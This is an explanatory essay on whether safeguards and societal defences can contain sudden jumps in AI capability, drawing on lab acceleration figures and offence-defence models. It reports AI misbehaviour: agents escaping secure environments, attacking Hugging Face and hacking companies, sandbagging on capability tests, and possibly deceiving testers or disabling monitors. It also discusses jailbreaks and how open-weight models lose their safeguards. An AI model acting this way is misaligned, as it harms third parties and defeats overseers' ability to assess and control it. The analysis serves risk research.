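# Can better defences alone contain a sudden jump in dangerous AI capability?

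## What a capability jump is and what defences are meant to do

AI systems sometimes gain abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into well-protected computer networks or helping someone make a dangerous virus. One response is to defend against that harm. Developers can train a system to refuse harmful requests and monitor how people use it, while others can fix vulnerable software, screen orders for dangerous materials and prepare for outbreaks. Another response is to limit the ability itself, by slowing its development or keeping most people from getting access to the most capable systems. Few people who work on the problem object to defence, but they disagree about whether it is enough on its own, especially when a dangerous ability arrives quickly.

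In September 2026, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies must also slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention has time to keep up. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. His first reason was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared, without claiming to have calculated it, that within six to twelve months a more capable and equally badly behaved swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked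 computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

By the middle of the month, the Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) had answered him in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They were "cautiously optimistic" that control over AI agents could keep pace with the agents' abilities, given the right investment and policy.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan also want urgent action, and they grant that AI may give attackers the advantage in cyber security. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei counted AI among the best tools for defence. They mostly disagree about whether defenders can get enough time without anyone slowing the technology down.

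### What counts as a jump

A capability jump is a rise in what AI can do that is large compared with the time others have to prepare for it. The same rise can be a jump for one defender and not for another. If AI became much better at breaking into hospital equipment over a year, that would be a jump for a hospital that needs three years to replace its old scanners, but not for a software company that can send out a repair overnight.

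Whether a rise in AI ability looks sudden also depends on whether it is measured against inputs or time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for handling very capable AI. The plan assumes that general AI ability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but it assumes nothing about how fast ability rises over time. If AI starts to do the research, research effort will increase sharply and ability will rise in step with it. Progress would then still be smooth relative to effort, but very steep from month to month. This matters because defenders mostly have to plan in calendar time. The paper adds that if AI also takes over much of the safety work, defenders will be able to prepare more each month.

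People use the word "jump" for three different things, and they need not happen together.

People sometimes use "capability jump" to mean fast growth. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by over 100 experts, states that how long AI agents can work on their own has doubled every seven months on average since 2019, which is more than a threefold rise each year. This growth is very fast, but anyone who had seen the trend could have expected it to continue.

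Sometimes they mean crossing a threshold, where steady improvement has a sudden consequence. If an attack on a network takes twenty steps and allows no second tries, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the attack about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 82% of the time. Real attacks are messier, and an agent can often try again. Still, long plans require reliability, and Shah and colleagues say that the risks they worry about most depend on carrying out such plans.

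A sudden jump can also mean that an ability arrives without warning. Some abilities are emergent, which Bengio and colleagues define as arising unexpectedly during training and being hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. Tests can also miss an ability that a model already has. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. An ability could therefore surprise defenders even if it grew at a normal pace and the model had had it for months.

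These differences matter because they call for different responses. Defenders who see fast growth coming can start early. A company that can identify a threshold in advance can forecast when its models will reach it and have precautions ready by then. If a jump comes as a surprise, defenders can rely only on the protections they already have in place.

Shah and colleagues think sudden gains in capability are acceptable so long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. Generality matters, they reason, because a model with only one exceptional new skill will usually get stuck on something else it does badly. That seems right for making a biological weapon, which takes materials and laboratory work as well as knowledge. It is less reassuring for hacking, which agents can carry out autonomously, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out.

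### Where defences act

A safeguard is a measure that a developer applies to its own model or to how the model is used. A societal defence is protection that people build outside the AI company. A defence can therefore act in three places: inside the model, around it, or outside the company.

Developers usually train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, gives the example of an Anthropic model that won't help a user make the nerve agent sarin. This training changes how the model responds but leaves most of its underlying knowledge intact. Developers would prefer to remove the dangerous ability entirely, but according to Shah and colleagues this has remained technically elusive, and it may damage useful abilities too. So users keep looking for jailbreaks, which are wordings that get past the refusal. Bengio and colleagues cite one project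 that collected more than 60,000 successful jailbreaks of leading models.

A developer can monitor the model with a classifier, a second program that estimates how likely a conversation is to be harmful. If the classifier repeatedly flags one customer's conversations, the developer can restrict that customer's access. The developer can also limit a risky model to vetted users and guard against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

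One societal defence is for companies that make DNA to order to compare each requested sequence with a database of pathogen fragments and halt production if they find a match. This screening works the same way whether or not the customer had help from an AI model, and regardless of whose model it was. Other societal defences help only during or after an attack. Bengio and colleagues list several for cyberattacks: splitting a network into segments so that operators can isolate the infected part, keeping offline backups to rebuild from without paying a ransom, and reporting incidents so that others can learn from them.

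Where a defence sits matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The download does not include the developer's classifiers, users can undo refusal training by modifying the model, and the developer cannot take the release back. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data shows some promise, since it is harder to add knowledge a model never had than to undo refusal training. Otherwise, protection against a dangerous open-weight model has to come from society.

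All these measures aim at containment, which means keeping the harm from a dangerous capability within tolerable limits, whether the threat is a person using it or the AI itself. This is less demanding than stopping every attack. If hackers shut down an electricity substation and the operator restores it by evening, most people would call that contained. But how much harm is tolerable depends on its kind, and a first failure is much less tolerable when it involves a disease that spreads from person to person.

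### Two threats that need different defences

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. Loss of control is harm done by an AI system acting against the intentions of those responsible for it, though Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For Shah and colleagues, the practical difference is who the adversary is. It is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, which they define as a system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend.

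Misuse doesn't require anything to have gone wrong with the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the point that a system can follow its user's instructions throughout, because the harmful goal comes from the user. The paper describes what such a person can do with a simple formula:

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

Here the user's effective capability depends on their own ability, the AI's ability, and *X*, their outside access, for example to tools or information. The formula is only schematic and nobody has put numbers into it, but it helps show what defences against misuse do. Refusals and customer vetting reduce how much of the AI's ability a malicious person can use. If *X* includes access to materials, DNA screening reduces *X*.

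Loss of control can happen with no malicious person involved. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Vetting customers would not have prevented this, because there was no customer. A better-sealed test environment, tighter limits on the agents' permissions, and closer monitoring of their actions could have helped. Shah and colleagues recommend this general approach, which treats the AI as an untrusted insider. But even a perfectly sealed test environment does nothing to stop a criminal who pays for a released model and asks it for help with a break-in.

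Worse, reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse. A model that reliably does what its user wants is less likely to act on goals of its own, but it is also more useful to someone who wants to cause harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI (making it pursue the goals people intend) plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They also argue that alignment methods that avoid this conflict are possible.

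Some defences work against both threats. Well-maintained software, for example, is harder for both people and AI systems to break into. The threats can also combine. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, in which case defenders would need both kinds of protection at once.

### The claim that defence is enough

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Kapoor and Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best argument for relying on defence. It notes that whether a task is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. A phishing attack, which tricks someone into giving up a password, might involve reading public profiles, picking out targets and writing a persuasive email. A model that helps with the email cannot tell whether it is working for a marketing department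 or a thief. Making it refuse would hurt the marketing department, and the thief could reword the request. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training don't have this problem, because they work at the point where the email is used to attack someone. The essay extends the argument to misaligned AI, which would also have to get past hardened infrastructure before it could do much damage.

The next step in the argument is that AI helps defenders find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before an attack. Restricting AI could therefore backfire, since defenders would lose a tool while determined attackers trained their own models. Restrictions are also brittle. If safety depends on only a few organisations having a capability, a single theft of model weights can undo it. Resilience is society's ability to withstand an attack, limit the damage and recover. It doesn't depend on keeping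 model weights secret, and it is supposed to help even when attackers suddenly become more capable.

The claim is that, with enough investment in safeguards and societal defences, society can contain a capability jump without slowing AI development or restricting access to it. None of the people above holds quite this view. Nouri wants export controls and safer models as well as AI built for defence. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay leaves military AI out of its analysis and advises policymakers to be ready to change course. This unqualified claim is still worth testing, because slowing development and restricting access both have drawbacks and may not be necessary.

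The claim also depends heavily on the words "enough investment". Bengio and colleagues find that efforts to make society resilient to AI are uneven and largely untested. The money they could identify was small next to spending on AI itself. Seed grants from the UK's AI Security Institute came to at most £4 million, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, which would narrow the gap considerably if it all went to resilience, but the pledge also covers other causes.

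Critics of the claim don't have to think that defences are bad. A vaccine can work perfectly and arrive after the epidemic. Their case is that good defences could still fail, and whether they are right depends on the answers to four questions:

- Can a dangerous capability rise faster than defenders can build and install protection, even if they see it coming?
- Does the same progress help attackers more than defenders? This is a question about the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy an attack is compared with defending against it, and the answer may be different for a large software company and a small water utility.
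- How long does a capability stay with a few careful developers before theft, imitation or an open-weight release puts it beyond the reach of their safeguards?
- What if the opponent is an AI system that can defeat the defence itself, for instance by deceiving its testers or switching off its monitors? According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), researchers dispute whether safety measures can ever be sufficient for highly capable systems.

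## How abruptly AI capabilities rise

An AI system can improve at an even pace for years and still become dangerous within a few months. This happens when a task has many steps and the agent has to get all of them right, as in the twenty-step network attack above. Longer tasks make the effect sharper. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at another more likely, its chance of completing *n* steps is

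$$P(\text{success}) = p^{n}$$

An agent that is 90% reliable per step completes a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time. If its reliability rises slightly, to 99% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time, which is more than a hundred times as often.

The table shows how this would look to someone watching for two years. It assumes, for illustration, that the agent's error rate halves every six months.

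| Month | Errors per step | Success in one attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 6 | 10% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 12 | 5% | 8% | 55% |
| 18 | 2.5% | 28% | 96% |
| 24 | 1.25% | 53% | over 99.9% |

The error rate falls at the same pace throughout, yet an attacker who can make ten attempts goes from a 5% chance of success to a 96% chance in one year. Tests of the whole attack would have given little warning, because a team that ran it ten times in month 6 would most likely have seen ten failures, as it would have in month 0.

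Abrupt changes happen in practice. One OpenAI model never got through the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network, and two later ones did so in every completed run. But the formula simplifies a good deal. An agent that lacks a necessary skill will fail at the same step every time, so ten attempts may be little more likely to succeed than one. Agents can also notice and fix their own mistakes, and one that is 90% reliable per step but repairs nine out of ten of its errors is in effect 99% reliable. A developer who trained a model to check its work more carefully, perhaps to make it a better programmer, could push its hacking ability over a threshold without teaching it anything new about hacking.

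METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, partly captures this with a measure called the 50% time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed human experts on a set of tasks, then found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For the best models of early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, it was around 110 minutes. In the simple formula above, halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps an agent can complete half the time. So the steady doubling of time horizons since 2019 is about what we would expect if errors had been falling at a steady rate.

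### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about apparent jumps since at least 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, scores stayed close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbed steeply.

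Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. A common method gives a point only if the whole answer is right, so a model that gets four digits out of five right scores the same as one that writes nonsense. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how far each was from the correct string, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. They also found that more than nine in ten of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

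This is a good argument against thinking that something mysterious happens inside a model at a certain size. It is much less comforting about harm. A thief who completes 49 of the 50 steps needed to move money out of a bank usually gets no money. The all-or-nothing score is a poor way to study how models learn, but it is close to how the bank would count its losses. (It is not exact, since a half-finished break-in can still expose passwords or leave a way back in.)

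Schaeffer and colleagues' result is useful to defenders because, if the underlying ability improves smoothly, they can measure an AI's reliability on the individual steps of an attack and estimate when the whole attack will start to work. To do this, they have to know which steps to measure, how many there are and how often the attacker can retry. A security team can work this out for a familiar kind of break-in, but much less easily for an attack that no one has thought of yet.

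### How fast scores have moved

Some recent jumps have been large. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test that puts the test-taker into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

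Solving puzzles is a different skill from breaking into a network, and a company can tailor its models to a famous test. Still, eight months is less time than many organisations need to approve a budget. In November, the same model also scored almost 30 points higher when the setup around it changed, so an evaluator using ordinary tools may underestimate what someone with better tools could get out of a model. Better tools can therefore raise effective capability without anyone releasing a new model.

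ARC-AGI-3 could be an unusual case, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found a clear acceleration in several broader measures of capability. It started around the release in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, so the group cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. This matters when comparing threats, because an agent can find out within seconds whether a program breaks into a computer, whereas laboratory work gives slower and less clear feedback.

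Hospitals, water utilities and other outsiders can plan only around the models they know about, so they also see the trend late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that capabilities jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. That argument fails once the company's unreleased models are included.

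### How AI speeds up its own development

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build more capable successors, which then help more. It starts with researchers giving an AI agent ordinary work, such as writing code, diagnosing a failed experiment or watching a training run. The team can then test more ideas each month. Some let the company get more capability out of the same chips, and it builds these into its next model. That model can do a larger share of the research, and the cycle repeats.

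The cycle won't necessarily accelerate progress. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Progress accelerates only if AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty. Otherwise, AI could be doing most of the research while capabilities rise no faster than before.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, roughly estimates how much faster methods would have to improve to double the pace of AI progress. Capability depends on computing power and methods. If the two used to contribute equally to progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

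But better methods also need two inputs, because researchers must test their ideas on computers. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important:

$$\text{rate of improvement in methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{research labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

If the supply of computing power for experiments doesn't change, making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra then raises the estimate to roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty, because ideas get harder to find. This would be like each researcher doing ten days' work every day.

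The formula shows why experiments could become a bottleneck. With fixed computing power, a hundredfold increase in research labour would make methods improve only ten times as fast. Even that may be an overestimate, because the formula assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. Some questions about how a large model behaves may be impossible to answer until someone trains one.

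Human work also limits how fast research can go. If AI did four fifths of the research instantly and people did the remaining fifth at their old speed, research would go only five times faster. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI similarly predicts that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. People at the company still decided which ideas to pursue and whether to scale up or deploy a system, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what its coding agents produced. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

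Checking takes time as well. In October OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Computers can check many mathematical proofs, but a flawed proposal for changing how a company trains its models may look good for weeks before anyone finds the problem.

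These bottlenecks may not hold, because companies are buying more chips and the human share of the work is shrinking. Whether progress is speeding up has to be measured, and the companies' figures seem at first to conflict.

### What the companies' figures measure

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The company weights tasks by how much human working time they take, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The estimate doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If that 26% took no human time and everything else stayed the same, the researchers would get through their work about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because people still supervise,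 or much larger, because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead.

OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Nobody helped the agents with these tasks. But researchers choose what to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the gain may come from people learning what agents are good at. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

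In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa calculates that coding agents had still more than doubled the average researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with the modelling, and the assumption about quality is a large one.

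Google DeepMind examined the pace of progress and found no significant speed-up, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, then gave recursive self-improvement much of the credit for its recent gains in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

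Both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady. The situation may also have changed between October and late November, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely about something the lab had measured more carefully a month before. The October finding deserves more weight because it came with numbers.

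The best evidence for a speed-up comes from METR, an outside evaluator whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up at 1.9-fold, though anything from 1.5 to 2.8 falls within the 95% confidence interval. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

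The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October, though other factors had probably mattered more at the start. They also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

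The public can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Staff impressions can't replace that evidence. Cotra mentions informal reports from Anthropic employees of a roughly twelvefold speed-up, close to the tenfold figure calculated above. But in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey on AI use gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people judge their own speed-up badly.

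The companies' figures conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic measured a share of the work and OpenAI measured a success rate, and both could rise a lot before overall progress did. The measurements of overall progress do differ, with roughly a doubling at Anthropic and a steady trend at Google DeepMind, and this may reflect a real difference between the two companies. AI has probably sped up progress in at least one leading lab. Cotra argues that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. One year of data from one company is not enough to tell whether the acceleration will compound.

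Even a single lasting doubling in the pace of AI progress would be a serious problem for defenders, because a capability that was two years away would arrive in one. Some defensive work would speed up too, especially finding and fixing bugs, but a utility that replaces its control systems every fifteen years would benefit little.

### Whether forecasts give warning

Good forecasts could make up for some of this, but the recent record is poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Someone who assumed that whatever these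 leaders predicted for six months' time would take six to eighteen months would have done well.

Todd forecast faster progress than most, but AI still improved faster than Todd predicted. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Forecasts for original mathematics were even less accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

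Most forecasters expected a stricter version of METR's time horizon, which requires an 80% success rate, to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It got there in April. Defenders might have planned around that forecast, and they would have been about eight months late.

Todd gives two main reasons for the errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low scores. If a model's score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees only a two-point gain will expect two more points, when the trend implies four.

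This record is limited evidence because the forecasts cover a single period of fast progress, so many of the misses reflect the same error. Forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd's prediction for AI companies' revenue may turn out too high. Progress over the next 18 months may also be slower than everyone expects. But preparing too late can leave a hospital open to attack, which is worse than wasting some money by preparing too early, so it makes sense for defenders to plan for faster progress than the median forecast.

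People close to the work were also surprised. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR (2026) observed in a July note on measuring research agents that a faster rise in capabilities becomes visible only once models with those capabilities exist. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

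Companies try to prepare for sudden jumps in capability by setting thresholds in advance. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. The review came out in November, about four months later. Some people expect dangerous behaviour to appear early, while it is still easy to correct, but that helps only if someone recognises it in time.

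Even a correct forecast may not lead to action. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that people at Anthropic strongly suspected for years that AI would reshape every area of policy. Most policymakers judged AI by what it could do at the time, which seemed no more alarming than a new consumer app, and left it alone. Amodei concedes that this was partly reasonable, since nobody knew what form the risks would take and rules written too early might have missed them. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, changed minds because its hacking abilities made the danger obvious. Amodei thinks government action was by then at least a year behind the technology.

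## How the balance between attack and defence shifts as both sides grow stronger

Being late matters less to defenders if they gain as much as attackers do from the same progress. A program that finds software flaws works as well for the company that wrote the software as for a thief. Researchers who study war have asked for decades when new technology favours the attacker. Part of the answer is that a technology can favour the attacker at first and the defender later.

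### Where the idea comes from

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its best-known form in a 1978 article on the security dilemma. In this dilemma, a country that arms itself to feel safer makes its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm too. Jervis argued that this competition gets fiercer when geography or technology makes attacking cheap and effective. When defending is easier, a country can protect itself without alarming its neighbours so much. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, counted Jervis's article among the most influential on international relations in 25 years.

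Jervis used the balance between attack and defence to mean both how much an attacker has to spend to overcome what the defender spends and how much a country gains by moving first. Most later scholars kept only the first meaning. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to beat $1 million of defending forces, the balance is 3:1.

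Such a ratio can change as both sides spend more, so $6 million will not always be just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show why. Suppose a country builds a wall along half its border. The wall is nearly useless because an attacker can walk round it. If both countries double their spending, the defender can finish the wall, and the attacker's extra soldiers may not make up for it. France's Maginot Line, a string of forts on its eastern border, did not cover the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and the German army took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

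### Why growth can help the attacker first and the defender later

To study this, Garfinkel and Dafoe use a contest success function, a formula that takes what each side has invested and gives the success the attacker can expect:

$$E[S] = F(A, D)$$

Here *A* is the attacker's investment, *D* is the defender's, and *S* is some measure of how well the attack goes. The question is whether the attacker does better or worse when *A* and *D* both increase and the ratio between them stays fixed.

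Their model of an invasion shows the pattern. Suppose an army can cross a border at ten places, each with room for at most 1,000 soldiers from either side. An attacker needs two soldiers for every defender to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly.

If each side has 1,000 soldiers, the defender can put only 100 at each crossing. The attacker sends everyone to one crossing, loses 200 soldiers and gets 800 through. With 3,000 soldiers on each side, the attacker can fill three crossings, and 1,200 get through. With 5,000 on each side, the defender has 500 soldiers at every crossing, enough to stop 1,000 attackers, so nobody gets through. Equal growth helped the attacker as long as there were thinly held crossings to exploit, and then it helped the defender.

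Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find it again in software. An attacker wants zero-days, which are flaws that the attacker knows about and the people responsible for the software do not. If the software has *N* flaws, the number of zero-days the attacker can expect to have is

$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

One unit of effort finds one flaw on average, so the attacker finds *A* flaws, up to the *N* that exist. The fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Because the two sides search independently, the defender will have missed the same share of the flaws the attacker finds.

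The table shows this calculation for a program with 100 flaws. The last column gives the effort at which an attacker who needs only one way in would expect to find one zero-day.

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days for an attacker who makes the same effort | Effort needed to expect one zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | impossible |

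When attackers and defenders search equally hard for flaws, the attacker's position improves until each side can find half of them, and then it worsens. Steady progress may therefore hurt defenders for quite a while before it helps them.

The last column is more discouraging. When a defender has found 90 of the 100 flaws, an attacker can expect to get in with one-ninth of the defender's work. The attacker has to work as hard as the defender only once the defender has found about 99. The defender does better if an attack needs several zero-days. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four. An attacker who needed four would have to find 40 flaws to beat a defender who had found 90.

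### The four conditions

Garfinkel and Dafoe name four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- Local defence superiority: an attack on a fully defended point achieves almost nothing. A flaw that the defender has also found no longer counts as a zero-day.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point. There are only so many flaws in a program, and only so many crossings on a border.
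- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a point that the defender has covered much less well.
- Aggregative success: the whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at even one.

The pattern can also arise without all four conditions, but they are a useful checklist for assessing a new kind of threat. Saturation is usually the condition in doubt.

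Missile defence probably fails on it. Consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If the ship spreads *D* interceptors evenly over *A* missiles, each interceptor has a probability *P* of hitting its missile, and each surviving missile has a probability *Q* of hitting the ship, then the expected number of hits is

$$E[S] = Q \times A \times (1 - P)^{D/A}$$

Suppose that a ship's interceptors each work 80% of the time and that every missile that gets past them hits. With one interceptor per missile, the ship takes two hits on average from ten missiles and twenty from a hundred, and the expected number of hits always rises with the size of the exchange. To keep it below one, the ship needs three interceptors per missile in an attack of 100, but five per missile in an attack of 1,000.

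The ship could escape this only by filling the sky with so many interceptors that nothing could get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, because the interceptors would obstruct and hit each other. They are less doubtful about defensive drones, which can hover in place, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn. A large enough swarm might be able to seal off the air around a target.

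They left phishing and attacks with pathogens for others to analyse. Phishing seems a poor candidate for saturation, because people forget their training, change jobs and get tired. A filter that stopped every phishing email before anyone read it would satisfy the conditions, but one that catches 99% would behave more like the interceptors. If attackers send a hundred times as many emails, a hundred times as many get through. For pathogens, much depends on how quickly protection reaches everyone who needs it.

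### What happens when one side gets ahead

So far, attack and defence have grown stronger at the same rate, but a sudden jump in capability may give one side a new ability before the other.

Suppose the attacker and the defender can each find 20 of the 100 flaws by hand, which leaves the attacker with 16 zero-days. Then a new AI tool lets anyone who has it find 80. Once both sides have the tool, the attacker again has 16 zero-days. Someone who compared only the beginning and the end would conclude that the tool had made no difference to security.

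Which side gains a capability first can matter more than which side it favours in the long run. If the attacker gets the tool first, it finds 80 flaws while the defender still finds 20, so it has 64 zero-days until the defender catches up. If the defender gets the tool first, the attacker has 4. The attacker therefore has sixteen times as many ways in when it gets the tool first, although the tool, the software and the eventual balance are the same in both cases.

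The damage depends on how long the lead lasts and how the attacker uses it. If the defender catches up before anyone exploits the 64 flaws, the flaws cause no harm. But even a short lead can do lasting harm, because fixing a flaw doesn't recover data that thieves have already copied, and an intruder may have left another way back in.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which was not built to study leads, has a single round in which both sides invest everything at once, so the figures above are separate snapshots placed in order. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding rounds would not change the basic scaling pattern, but they have not examined this in depth. Jervis's neglected question about the advantage of moving first is closer to the problem of a capability jump, although he meant attacking first rather than acquiring the tool first.

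### How far to trust the software model

The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated. This may be wrong if both use similar AI tools, which would tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that more overlap favours the defender. In the extreme case, both sides find flaws in exactly the same order, easiest first, and an attacker with equal effort finds none that the defender has missed.

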